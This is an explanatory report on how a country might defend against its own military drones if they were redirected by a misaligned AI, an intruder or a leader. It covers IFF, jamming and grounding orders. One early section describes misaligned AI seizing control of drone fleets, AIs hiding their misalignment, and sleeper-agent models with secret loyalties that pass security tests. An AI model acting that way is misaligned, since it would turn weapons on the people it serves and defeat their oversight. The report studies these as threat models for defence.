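# Counter-Drone Defenses Against a State's Own Autonomous Fleet

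## The scenario and how a counter-drone system works

A counter-drone system combines sensors, command software and weapons to find, identify and stop drones. Militaries, police forces and airports buy these systems to protect places from enemy aircraft and from people who fly without permission. The part that stops the drone, called the effector, can be a radio jammer, a laser, a microwave weapon, a gun or a second drone that rams the first. Nets and shelters provide some of the same protection without shooting at anything. The war in Ukraine shows why militaries want this equipment. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, said drones accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes, as Thomas reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

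A country with a large drone force has another reason to care how well counter-drone equipment works, because its own drones could one day attack it under the control of an AI system with its own goals, a hacker, or a leader trying to seize power. Jammers, lasers and nets that work against a foreign army's or a smuggler's drones might not help in that case, since the attacking drones, their maintenance crews and the defenses would all belong to the same state.

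### A redirected fleet and its parts

A redirected fleet is a state's own drones or robots turned against its people or lawful government. Loyal forces are the people and machines still under that government's command.

The vehicles are only one part of a fleet. Mission software, some of it on board and some at headquarters, holds the routes, maps and target-recognition models. Command links (radio, satellite, sometimes a fiber-optic cable that unspools behind the drone) carry orders out and video back. The bases have the chargers, fuel, launch rails and warheads. Ground crews fit the warhead, prepare the drone for launch and repair the drones that return.

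How much an attacker needs ground crews depends on which drones it controls. A one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and explodes on its target, needs a crew only once, while a small quadcopter needs a fresh battery after well under an hour in the air. If the crews refuse to work, the attacker is left with the drones already airborne or ready to launch, plus any that machines can service.

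A change could spread fastest through software. Ukrainian firms sell autonomy as an add-on module, a compact chip with embedded software and sometimes a camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that such modules fit small attack quadcopters, long-range strike drones and gun turrets on ground robots. RAND, a US policy research organization, writes about robots in general that millions of them could be "a software update away" from becoming adversaries. It also thinks that existing security practice, properly applied, could reduce the danger.

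### Three routes to redirection

The attacker may be the AI itself. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. If a military lets such a system run its drones, the system can send orders through the proper channels without breaking into anything. Khursheed and Turner argued that this could happen in an August 2026 post, "Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over". *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, mentions only in passing that plotters might stage a coup with AI systems that conceal their misalignment, then lose power to those systems. The AI would need to be capable of something like planning. CSIS describes the models aboard Ukrainian drones as small ones, trained on small datasets for jobs such as recognizing a vehicle, and it makes little sense to think of those as having ambitions. The worry is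 about a more general system in the software that plans missions and assigns targets, or a later generation of onboard models.

An intruder takes control from outside the chain of command. Forethought imagines a small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else, which disables part of an automated military and seizes the rest. Forethought argues that the group might be able to break into enough systems at once because the systems may have flaws in common. If one developer's AI designs most of them in a hurry, it may reuse the same software throughout. In April 2025 Forethought judged that military systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for a coup by hacking. An intruder might also gain control before the systems are delivered. A developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, so that it passes its security tests and serves the military normally until a hidden principal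 gives the order. Researchers have built "sleeper agents" that work roughly like this, though Forethought judged that AI systems at the time were capable only of basic deception that was easy to discover.

A leader can misuse a military AI that simply obeys orders, without hacking it or relying on a defect in its goals. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, which Forethought considers a crucial check on power throughout history. In one of its scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey the head of state. Lawyers and generals might not catch this problem, because the head of state is often the formal commander of the military and so has a respectable reason to ask for obedience. It is also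 hard to specify which orders a machine should refuse, and in a crisis a rushed deployment can look like the lesser evil.

By any of these routes, an attacker might need only a fraction of the forces, provided the rest stay out of it.

### How autonomous and how networked drones are in late 2026

All three routes are easier where machines do more of the work, so it helps to know which tasks people still do. The label "autonomous" doesn't reliably show this. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. But Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Some forms of autonomy are also old. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a missile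 that flies some distance, switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, with no human supervision after the pilot presses the button.

According to CSIS, Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI enhancements. The AI mostly helped with the last stretch of a flight. An operator chose the target, the software locked on from about a kilometer away, and the drone steered itself in, which raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and small drones that people operated by remote control.

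On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, apparently with no operator in contact with it. This account comes from a New York Times investigation relayed in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator link, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars, with stored images of the terrain for navigation and code that showed which kinds of target the drone could recognize. A person had apparently chosen the gas station and programmed the flight, and the drone then picked its own aim point, such as a propane tank.

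Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. They were probably not the first such deaths in the war, since Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, reports that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test about two years earlier.

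These remain exceptions. Meduza reported that, as of August 2026, the only machine vision in use at scale locked onto targets an operator had already chosen, while both armies were testing systems that choose their own. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that drones were still largely remote controlled. He expected competition to push people out of the loop eventually, but thought it would take decades for war to become too fast for human thinking. The Zaporizhzhia strike shows that a cheap computer can already do the narrower job of choosing what to hit at a given address, but it does not refute his forecast. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure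 ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

People load, arm and launch most drones in service, and they pick the targets. Someone who wanted to redirect such a fleet today would have to win over the crews, deceive them with false orders and coordinates, or use only the drones that need no crew.

Networking is separate from autonomy, and more of one can mean less of the other. Ukraine's military increasingly requires its drones to feed data into shared systems such as Delta, which gives commanders a common picture of the battlefield. CSIS found that swarming was still limited to small experiments and that nobody had yet developed a true swarm, in which drones communicate and adapt together. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no link at all, so nobody could have hijacked them in flight or called them back. An intruder would have had to alter their maps and target lists before launch.

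The Pentagon intends to gather the U.S. military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, with an initial capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The drones would not necessarily share one control link, and much of the command's mission is to build and sustain them. Still, Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and a unified command makes that rule harder to keep and more important.

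### The defensive chain

Counter-drone systems work in five steps: detect, track, identify, decide, and defeat. In an illustrative case, a small fixed-wing attack drone flies toward an electricity substation at 50 meters a second. If the defenders detect it 10 kilometers out, they have 200 seconds before it reaches the substation.

Counter-drone systems usually detect drones with radar. A radar's range grows only with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the target reflects radar, so a drone that reflects a hundredth as much as a light aircraft is detected at about a third of the distance. Flying low shortens that distance further because hills and buildings block the beam. Radio receivers can pick up a drone's control and video signals, often before radar detects it, but they would not have detected the radio-silent drones at Zaporizhzhia. Microphones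 can detect some of the drones that other sensors miss. Ukraine's acoustic network, Zvook, supplies data to the same kind of shared picture as the reconnaissance drones do.

A single radar return could be a bird, so the command software joins successive returns into a track with a speed and heading, predicts the object's next position, and points a daylight or infrared camera at it. The precision required of the track depends on the effector. A jammer with a wide beam needs only a rough direction, whereas a laser has to stay on one small patch of a moving airframe until it burns through.

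To identify the drone, the defenders have to determine its type and owner. They can use camera images, the flicker that spinning propellers add to a radar echo, and the pattern of any radio signal to help identify the type. They rely on coded radio replies, known as identification friend or foe, and on knowing who should be flying there to establish ownership.

Then someone decides whether to engage the drone, and with what. The risks of falling debris, hitting a passing airliner and interfering with other people's radios all weigh against engaging. Operators can automate this decision. ChinaTalk explains that the crew of a ship with Phalanx guns can switch on an algorithm that targets incoming missiles when there are too many for the crew to handle. If tracking, identification and the decision take 90 seconds in total, the drone is now 5.5 kilometers away and 110 seconds remain.

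The effectors use that time in different ways. A jammer drowns out the control link or the satellite navigation signal, and a spoofer feeds the drone a false position. A laser heats the airframe until part of it fails, while a microwave weapon disrupts or burns out the electronics. Guns and interceptor drones damage the drone physically. If the first attempt fails, the defenders have to notice and try again in the seconds left. Nets and shelters around the substation help protect it from leakers, the drones that get past these defenses.

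Engineers designed this chain to stop attackers from outside, and current US policy also focuses on them. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The instruction followed a surge of incursions over bases and was meant to help take down "unauthorized" drones. A redirected drone, however, may look fully authorized. It can carry valid codes, take off from inside the defended area and appear as friendly in command software it shares with the defense.

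Detection and defeat hold up better, in principle. A drone's radar echo doesn't depend on who owns it, and neither does its vulnerability to a laser. Loyal forces also have their own drones' frequencies, radar signatures and perhaps source code, which nobody has for an enemy's newest model.

### Five conditions for a defense

To protect a country from its own redirected fleet, a defense must meet five conditions:

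1. It must see the drone, including one that flies low and transmits nothing.
2. It must treat the drone as hostile, although the drone's codes and markings are those of its own side.
3. It must be able to stop the drone with the effectors at hand.
4. It must cope with the numbers, in the time between the first warning and the first impact.
5. It must stay in loyal hands, which covers the weapons, their operators and the software that joins them.

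The pessimistic argument is that a defense must meet all five conditions. If it met each with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, it would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the conditions are linked, since whoever controls the command software could keep the drones labeled as friendly and switch off the effectors at the same time. If failures tend to occur together, the chance of meeting all five conditions is better than a third (0.8 at most), but a defense that fails is more likely to fail in several ways at once. The optimistic argument is that a partial defense can still be useful. Stopping half of an attack may save the government or give loyal forces the hours they need to shut down the bases. Some protections also work without meeting every condition. A net over a doorway, for example, works even if nobody has detected the drone or knows whose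 it is.

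## Recognizing a friendly drone as an attacker

Once defenders are tracking a drone, they need to know its identity (whose it is) and its intent (what it is about to do). Against a foreign air force, identity usually reveals intent, since an enemy attack drone over the capital is there to attack. Defenders rely heavily on this inference. In *Breaking the Shield*, a survey of drone defenses in a US military journal, Kallenborn and Plichta (2024) treat identification as working out whether an incoming drone is a friend or a foe. They add that intelligence agencies seldom have the means to learn the location and intent of every drone threat. Defenders who infer intent from identity will misjudge a redirected drone, because it belongs to their own side.

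### What a redirected drone would show

Military aircraft recognize each other mainly by identification friend or foe (IFF). A missile battery or fighter sends a coded query, and a transponder on the other aircraft answers automatically. The current Western standard, Mode 5, encrypts both messages. Asia Times reports that Mode 5 changes its code every few seconds, while the older Mode 4 changed its code once a day. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes Mode 5's "Lethal Interrogation", a last query before firing that draws a reply even from a transponder in standby.

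The changing codes stop an enemy from recording a reply and playing it back later, but they don't protect against a drone that has the right key loaded. That drone would answer correctly every time, even while attacking, and the crew would hold fire. A missing reply is only weak evidence that a drone is hostile, because IFF can only confirm friends. A silent drone might be an enemy, a civilian drone or a friend with a broken transponder.

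Many small drones have no transponder, though this is changing. Ukraine has UA DroneID, which the drone group Aerorozvidka and the security firm Cossack Labs developed with government support, according to Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* (2025). Russia is testing an identifier that weighs less than 90 grams, as United24 Media's *Russia integrates friend or foe recognition into battlefield drones* describes. If such devices work, crews will shoot down fewer of their own drones. But crews will also have more reason to trust a correct reply, which would make them less likely to fire on a redirected drone that still gives one.

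Remote ID is the civilian counterpart. US rules require most civil drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position and speed, and the location of the operator or takeoff point, which anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can read. The rules don't cover military drones, so a redirected one would probably broadcast nothing. A redirected police drone might broadcast a valid message, but software on the drone composes that message, so an attacker who controls the software can change it.

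Defenders can also keep a list of approved drones to avoid attacking their own. Some counter-drone systems are selective enough to use one. The maker of EnforceAir, which takes over a drone's controls and lands it, told the trade magazine European Security & Defence that the system does not interfere with authorized drones. But a redirected drone would still be on the list and so would be protected. An attacker who could edit the list could also remove loyal drones from it, exposing them to the defenses.

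A library of radio signatures identifies a drone's model. European Security & Defence describes ARDRONIS, a German system that compares the signals it receives with stored drone profiles and can detect a small quadcopter from up to five kilometers away. A redirected drone would match its profile very well, since the state knows its own equipment, but so would a loyal drone of the same model. ARDRONIS also finds the direction of the operator's control unit, which is more useful because a military drone taking orders from an apartment block would look very suspicious. This clue would be missing if an AI sent its orders through the proper channels, or if the drone had no radio link, like the Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia or the fiber-optic drones that Euromaidan Press' *You can't jam what you can't identify* (2026) describes.

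Defenders can compare a drone's track with its filed flight plan. But an attacker who has compromised the mission-planning software can write that plan. An attacker who can't change the plan can have the drone follow its approved route until it is near the target. At 50 meters a second, a drone that leaves its route five kilometers from a target arrives 100 seconds later. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, recommended safe return corridors to protect friendly aircraft from friendly missiles. A redirected aircraft could use the same corridors to get close to a target.

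Of these methods, only observing a drone's behavior gives direct evidence of its intent. The command software can raise an alarm when a drone dives, speeds up or heads for a place it has no reason to visit. A redirected drone must eventually do something like this, though perhaps only in its last seconds. These alarms work best in places where loyal drones never go. If a government keeps its own armed drones several kilometers away from parliament, any that comes closer is suspect, whatever its transponder replies. The alarms work badly near an air base, because loyal drones descend toward the runway all day.

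### Trusting the codes or doubting them

Defenders who trust valid codes will probably let the first strike through. If they distrust every friendly drone, they will shoot down drones that aren't attacking, including some that could have helped find the attackers. A behavior alarm looks like a reasonable compromise because crews can trust the codes until a drone acts strangely.

Suppose that a country's forces make 1,000 friendly drone flights a day and that the alarm wrongly flags 0.5% of them. That produces five false alerts a day, or about 1,825 a year. If the year's only attack uses 20 redirected drones and the alarm catches them all, 20 of the year's 1,845 alerts are real, or about 1%. Crews who had checked a few hundred false alerts might well start to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

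Whether a crew should shoot at a flagged drone depends on what they stand to lose. Let *p* be the chance that the drone is an attacker, *S* the harm a strike would do and *D* the cost of losing a loyal drone. Shooting makes sense when *p* × *S* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*. If a strike would do $10 million of damage and the drone is a $1,000 quadcopter, the crew should fire whenever *p* exceeds about 0.01%, so an alarm that is right 1% of the time is good enough. If the drone cost $30 million, they should wait until *p* reaches 75%. A military that buys drones on Ukraine's scale could easily absorb the loss of five quadcopters a day. This calculation leaves out harm to people under the falling debris and to any crewed aircraft flagged by mistake, either of which could matter far more than the price of the drone.

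A second check would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first. Two independent tests that each mistake 0.5% of loyal flights for attacks would both be wrong about the same flight once in 40,000 flights, or once every 40 days at 1,000 flights a day. The second test could be a phone call to the unit that launched the drone, but a call takes time. The errors are also not independent if both tests rely on the same compromised software.

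This problem arose in the 2003 Iraq war, where the US Army and its allies had 60 batteries of the Patriot air-defense missile system. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. Each flight could pass several batteries, so the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft while engaging only nine missiles, even though their error rate per flight was about a hundredth of the 0.5% in the example.

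### Mistakes without treachery

The first of the two was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22, 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a Patriot battery shot it down, killing both airmen. The Patriot software used very broad criteria to recognize anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and the jet's flight profile met those criteria as it began its descent. The battery queried the jet's IFF and got no answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

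Three days later, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the battery had targeted the jet, and on April 2 a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

Better equipment has not ended these mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The Navy's investigation, summarized in *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025), found that the ship's IFF and its data link to other units had been failing for weeks. Its crew believed that all the friendly jets had landed, and somebody had tagged these two as "unknown". On December 4, 2026, a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait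 of Hormuz. The military's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses that phrase instead of "friendly fire".

Friendly fire has also hit drones. On February 26, 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Lawmakers who had been briefed said it belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *Our heads are exploding*). The agencies' joint statement described a "seemingly threatening" drone inside military airspace. In other words, the crew acted on the drone's location and apparent behavior, and was wrong about who owned it.

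Accounts conflict about an earlier laser incident near El Paso that month. Customs and Border Protection fired at what it thought was a Mexican cartel's drone. An official told NPR (2026) that the agency had shot the object down, and TWZ's *Airspace closure over laser weapon use a glaring example* (2026) cites several reports that it was a Mylar balloon. Funk and Toropin write that the laser hit nothing.

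In Ukraine the problem is more routine. dev.ua (2025) cites crowded airspace and misunderstandings between units as reasons to adopt a common drone ID, which would reduce damage to the military's own aircraft. Jamming adds to the danger because a jammer can cut off a friendly drone as easily as an enemy one if both use the same frequencies. A crew can therefore cut off a friendly drone without having identified it as friendly or hostile.

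The best-documented friendly-fire cases are poor evidence that anyone would shoot down a redirected drone. They show that crews under threat do fire on their own side's aircraft, but they involve a friend whose IFF failed. The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado, and a redirected drone with a working transponder would give exactly that reply.

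The loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, may come closer to the case of a redirected drone. US Central Command first said that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at them. All crew members survived. Both types of jet carry IFF, and it is unclear why it did not prevent the shooting or whether the pilot meant to attack American aircraft. Unverified footage suggests the pilot fired from close enough to recognize the target by eye, according to The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026).

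If the report is right, the American crews faced the same problem as a country whose own drones have been redirected against it. The aircraft that attacked them belonged to an ally and was allowed to be there. The crews could not have learned from correct IFF replies that it was about to fire missiles. One of the F-15Es was flying straight and level when it was hit, apparently without warning.

### After the first strike

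The best reply to this pessimism is that recognizing attackers gets easier once the attack has begun. Before the first strike, almost every alarm is false because almost every drone is loyal. Suppose the defenders learn after that strike that about 50 of the 1,000 drones in the air are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.5% of loyal drones would flag 45 attackers and about five loyal drones, so about nine in ten alarms would be real even though the sensors had not improved.

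However, the false-alarm rate might rise in combat. The *Gettysburg*, Kuwait and Hormuz shootings all came during or soon after drone or missile attacks, when crews were expecting more. If fear and confusion raised the rate to 5%, the alarm would flag about 48 loyal drones along with the 45 attackers, and a crew that fired on every alarm would hit more loyal drones than attackers.

Defenders can avoid much of this difficulty by ordering every loyal drone to land and treating any that keep flying as hostile. Obedience is harder to fake than a code, because a drone that lands to appear loyal has to stop attacking. The test also works on drones with valid credentials. Commanders loyal to Turkey's government faced a similar problem with crewed aircraft during the 2016 coup attempt, when rebel pilots flew the air force's own F-16s.

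Someone with the legal authority to order fire on government aircraft must first realize that the attack comes from the state's own fleet. The order to land then has to reach the loyal units by a channel that the attacker does not control, such as a separate radio network or a telephone call to each base. A drone flying without a radio link would not receive the order and would be mistaken for an attacker, so the defenders would need to know its route in advance or accept its loss.

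A complete grounding would remove part of the defense, because it would include interceptor drones. If the defenders exempt the interceptors, they must again rely on codes or approved lists for them. They could limit the damage by confining the interceptors to a small area and having crews who know each other launch them. An attacker might also use a few drones to provoke a grounding, keep the rest parked as if they were obeying, and launch those later. To prevent this, ground crews would have to remove the batteries or warheads from drones that had landed.

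Revoking codes takes longer than grounding the fleet. A central office issues the keys, so it can also withhold them. According to the manufacturer RTX, the Pentagon's IFF program office did this to a whole generation of equipment when it stopped generating Mode 4 keys in June 2020. But a key already loaded in a drone works until it expires, which could take most of a day with a daily key. Replacement keys then have to reach every loyal battery and aircraft. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had never loaded the coalition's Mode 1 codes, a simpler unencrypted set, probably because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Any loyal aircraft that missed the new key would show up as "unknown", as the Super Hornets did. Grounding the fleet first and changing the keys afterward would therefore be safer.

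It is hard to estimate how long grounding a large drone fleet would take, since no country has had to do it. The decision alone could take several minutes. In the *Gettysburg*'s strike group, almost five minutes passed between the first report of the engagement and any order to stop, even though a voice on the radio had called "Stop shooting at us." On September 11, 2001, US controllers took roughly two and a half hours to clear the country's airspace of civil aircraft, although the pilots could hear them and wanted to comply. Small quadcopters would come down sooner as their batteries ran out, while some large surveillance drones can stay up for more than a day. A drone that starts 50 kilometers away and flies at 50 meters a second arrives in about 17 minutes, so a grounding order is likely to come too late for the first wave and to help most against the next.

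## Jamming, spoofing and seizing control links

A grounding order only works on drones that still accept commands from loyal forces. Against the rest, the cheapest weapon is usually a radio transmitter. Defenders can jam a drone's signals with noise, spoof its satellite navigation, or take it over by sending commands in its own control protocol.

A transmitter runs on electricity, so its crew doesn't run out of ammunition. A jammer can also affect every drone in its beam at once. But jamming and spoofing leave the warhead intact, and neither they nor seizing the control link works on a drone that doesn't use radio signals.

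### Noise, false positions and false commands

In an interview for *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares a drone's control signal to a song. A jammer can drown out the song with a bigger loudspeaker, or play another rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't separate the two voices.

Jamming noise has to reach the link's receiver, which is on the drone for the control link and, as the textbook *EW 102* points out, at the ground station for the video link. Pilots of small attack drones steer by video, and Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* calls video transmission an acute vulnerability for both armies in Ukraine. But a jammer guarding a government building is better placed to attack the control link, because the drone comes toward it while the ground station may stay behind a hill many kilometers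 away.

How a jammed drone responds depends on its programming. Drones typically land or return home, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Soft Kill*, an overview of counter-drone systems. Some keep flying. Others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal, and Secret's unit exploits this by switching its jammer on and off, which can keep a drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

Satellite navigation is easier to disrupt because its signals are so weak. At ground level they are fainter than a GPS receiver's own background noise, and a one-watt transmitter 10 kilometers away delivers more than ten thousand times as much power as a satellite signal does. The receiver times signals from at least four satellites and calculates its position from the differences. A spoofer sends imitation signals with altered timing, and an error of one microsecond corresponds to 300 meters of distance.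 The drone may then fly steadily to the wrong place. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reports that Ukraine has used spoofing to send Shaheds, Russia's main long-range attack drones, off course and has tricked some into landing.

Taking over a drone requires more knowledge, because the defender has to send commands in the right format and the drone has to accept them. In *Government Playing a Dangerous Game With Drone Cybersecurity*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) says that many consumer drones still use unencrypted channels and lack strong checks on who is sending commands. During the 2026 World Cup, the FBI took over and grounded drones that came too close to the stadium in Inglewood, California. Secret's unit used a cruder trick that worked for a time. It sent Russian drones a command to reconnect to their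 operator, and the drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell.

A well-designed military drone checks each command for a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. An outsider can't take over the drone without that key or a flaw in the software. Jamming requires neither, which is why armies rely on it more.

### How strong the jammer must be

Whether jamming works depends mainly on how much stronger the noise is than the control signal when both arrive at the drone. In free space, a transmitter's power spreads over a sphere, so the received power falls with the square of the distance. The Friis equation gives it as

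received power = *P* × *G* × *g* × λ² / (4π*R*)²

where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* the gain of its antenna (how well it concentrates power toward the drone), *g* the gain of the drone's antenna, λ the wavelength and *R* the distance. *Objective 3.10*, a course text from the US Air Force Academy, applies the equation once to the radio and once to the jammer, then divides one by the other. The wavelength, the 4π and the drone's own antenna cancel out. With the jammer on top, the jamming-to-signal ratio is

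*J*/*S* = (*Pj* × *Gj* × *Rc*²) / (*Pc* × *Gc* × *Rj*²)

where *j* marks the jammer and *c* the control transmitter. Suppose that a 100-watt jammer is 2 kilometers from the drone and a 1-watt control transmitter is 10 kilometers away, with equal antennas and bandwidth. Then

*J*/*S* = (100 / 1) × (10 / 2)² = 100 × 25 = 2,500

Engineers usually express this ratio in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 2,500 is about 34 dB. The jammer's greater power accounts for a factor of 100, and its being closer accounts for a factor of 25. An ordinary control link would fail long before the noise was 2,500 times as strong as the signal.

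Military links resist jamming by spreading each signal over a much wider band than the data needs. The transmitter multiplies every bit by a fast code, and a receiver with the same code reassembles the signal, which also spreads the jammer's noise across the whole band. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Reading — EP for Communications* calculates that a code with 1,000 elements per bit reduces the jammer's advantage by a factor of 1,000, or 30 dB. In its example, the remaining noise would still be 2.5 times as strong as the signal, a 4 dB advantage.

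That would still break the link, since a receiver normally needs the signal to be stronger than the noise. *EW 102* therefore distinguishes this "processing gain" from the jamming margin, which is the gain minus equipment losses and the signal-to-noise ratio the receiver needs. If the receiver needs 10 dB, a processing gain of 30 dB leaves a margin of at most 20 dB, and the jammer easily breaks the link. If the margin itself is 30 dB, the jammer breaks the link with only 4 dB to spare. It would lose that advantage if it were 3.2 kilometers from the drone instead of 2, or if the control transmitter raised its power to 2.5 watts.

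The table shows how far from the drone the same jammer can be and still break the link when the control transmitter is 10 kilometers away.

| Jamming margin of the link | Jammer's maximum distance from the drone |
|---|---|
| 0 dB | 100 km |
| 10 dB | 32 km |
| 20 dB | 10 km |
| 30 dB | 3.2 km |
| 40 dB | 1 km |

The first figure is theoretical because the jammer needs a clear line of sight, and a drone flying at an altitude of 100 meters would be hidden by the horizon well before it was 100 kilometers away. The 30 dB figure matters more for a city. A jammer with a radius of 3.2 kilometers covers about 32 square kilometers, so a capital 30 kilometers across would need more than 20 of them even if their coverage areas didn't overlap.

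The free-space formula is also a simplification, because near the ground, signals reflected from the surface partly cancel the direct ones. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in the electronic-warfare trade journal JED, uses a model in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance. With the two transmitters' antennas at equal heights, the example's ratio becomes 100 × 5⁴ = 62,500, or 48 dB. The steeper falloff helps whichever transmitter is closer to the receiver, usually the jammer. The free-space formula works better for a drone well above the rooftops.

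The attacker can also move its transmitter closer by relaying commands through a second drone. If that drone is one kilometer away, the ratio falls from 2,500 to 25, or 14 dB, which a link with a 20 dB margin would tolerate. Mesh networks, in which each drone passes messages to its neighbors, get much of their resistance to jamming from these shorter links.

### What has weakened jamming since 2024

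The most direct countermeasure is to stop using radio. A fiber-optic drone gets its commands through its cable, so a jammer has no signal to interfere with. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, September 2026) reported that fiber-optic models made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. The Guard may be unusual among Ukrainian forces, since the Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia. The Atlantic Council reports that Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and China's military are also adopting fiber-optic drones.

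*Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026), which draws on interviews with 28 people in Kyiv, notes that a fiber-optic cable limits a drone's range, altitude and ability to maneuver. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometer spool rose from about $300 to about $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled attack drone can cost as little as $350. Each cable also leads back to a control station, which loyal forces could find and raid.

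Radios have also improved. A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second in an order shared only by the transmitter and receiver, so a jammer that can't predict the next channel has to cover all of them. Bluetooth uses 79 channels, so a 100-watt jammer covering all of them puts only about 1.3 watts into each, a loss of 19 dB. But the jammer might need to block only some of the channels, because a link that keeps losing a third of its messages may be useless for steering. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* describes how successful Ukrainian jamming pushed Russian developers first to fiber optics and then to jam-resistant mesh modems, both imported from China.

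Satellite navigation is harder to attack if the drone has an antenna array that can filter out signals from the jammer's direction. Encrypted military signals also prevent an outsider from forging a position, though noise can still drown them out. Even without satellites, a drone can estimate its position from its speed and heading. A heading error of one degree puts it about 90 meters off after 5 kilometers and 870 meters off after 50. Jamming only around the target may therefore make little difference if the target is a large building, whereas jamming along the whole route could make the drone miss by several streets.

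A drone that navigates by camera can correct this drift by comparing the ground below with stored images. Sweijs and colleagues found that Ukrainian developers had built such systems to work without satellite navigation or a radio link, mainly because of jamming.

Onboard target recognition protects a drone from control-link jamming during the last part of its flight. The Ukrainian modules that CSIS studied lock on from about a kilometer away, so a jammer has to break the link before then. In the example with a 30 dB margin, the jammer reaches 3.2 kilometers, which leaves 2.2 kilometers where it can stop the drone before lock-on. A drone flying at 50 meters a second crosses that distance in 44 seconds. With a 40 dB margin, the jammer doesn't work until the drone is close enough to lock on and no longer needs its operator.

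### How much jamming still stops

Jamming was at a high point in late 2024. Of the 105 Shahed-type drones Russia launched on October 2, Ukraine shot down 78, and 23 (22%) were "lost" to electronic warfare. Over the next two months the share lost rose to 45%, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, citing the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. These figures include decoys, so they don't show that jamming prevented nearly half of the strikes.

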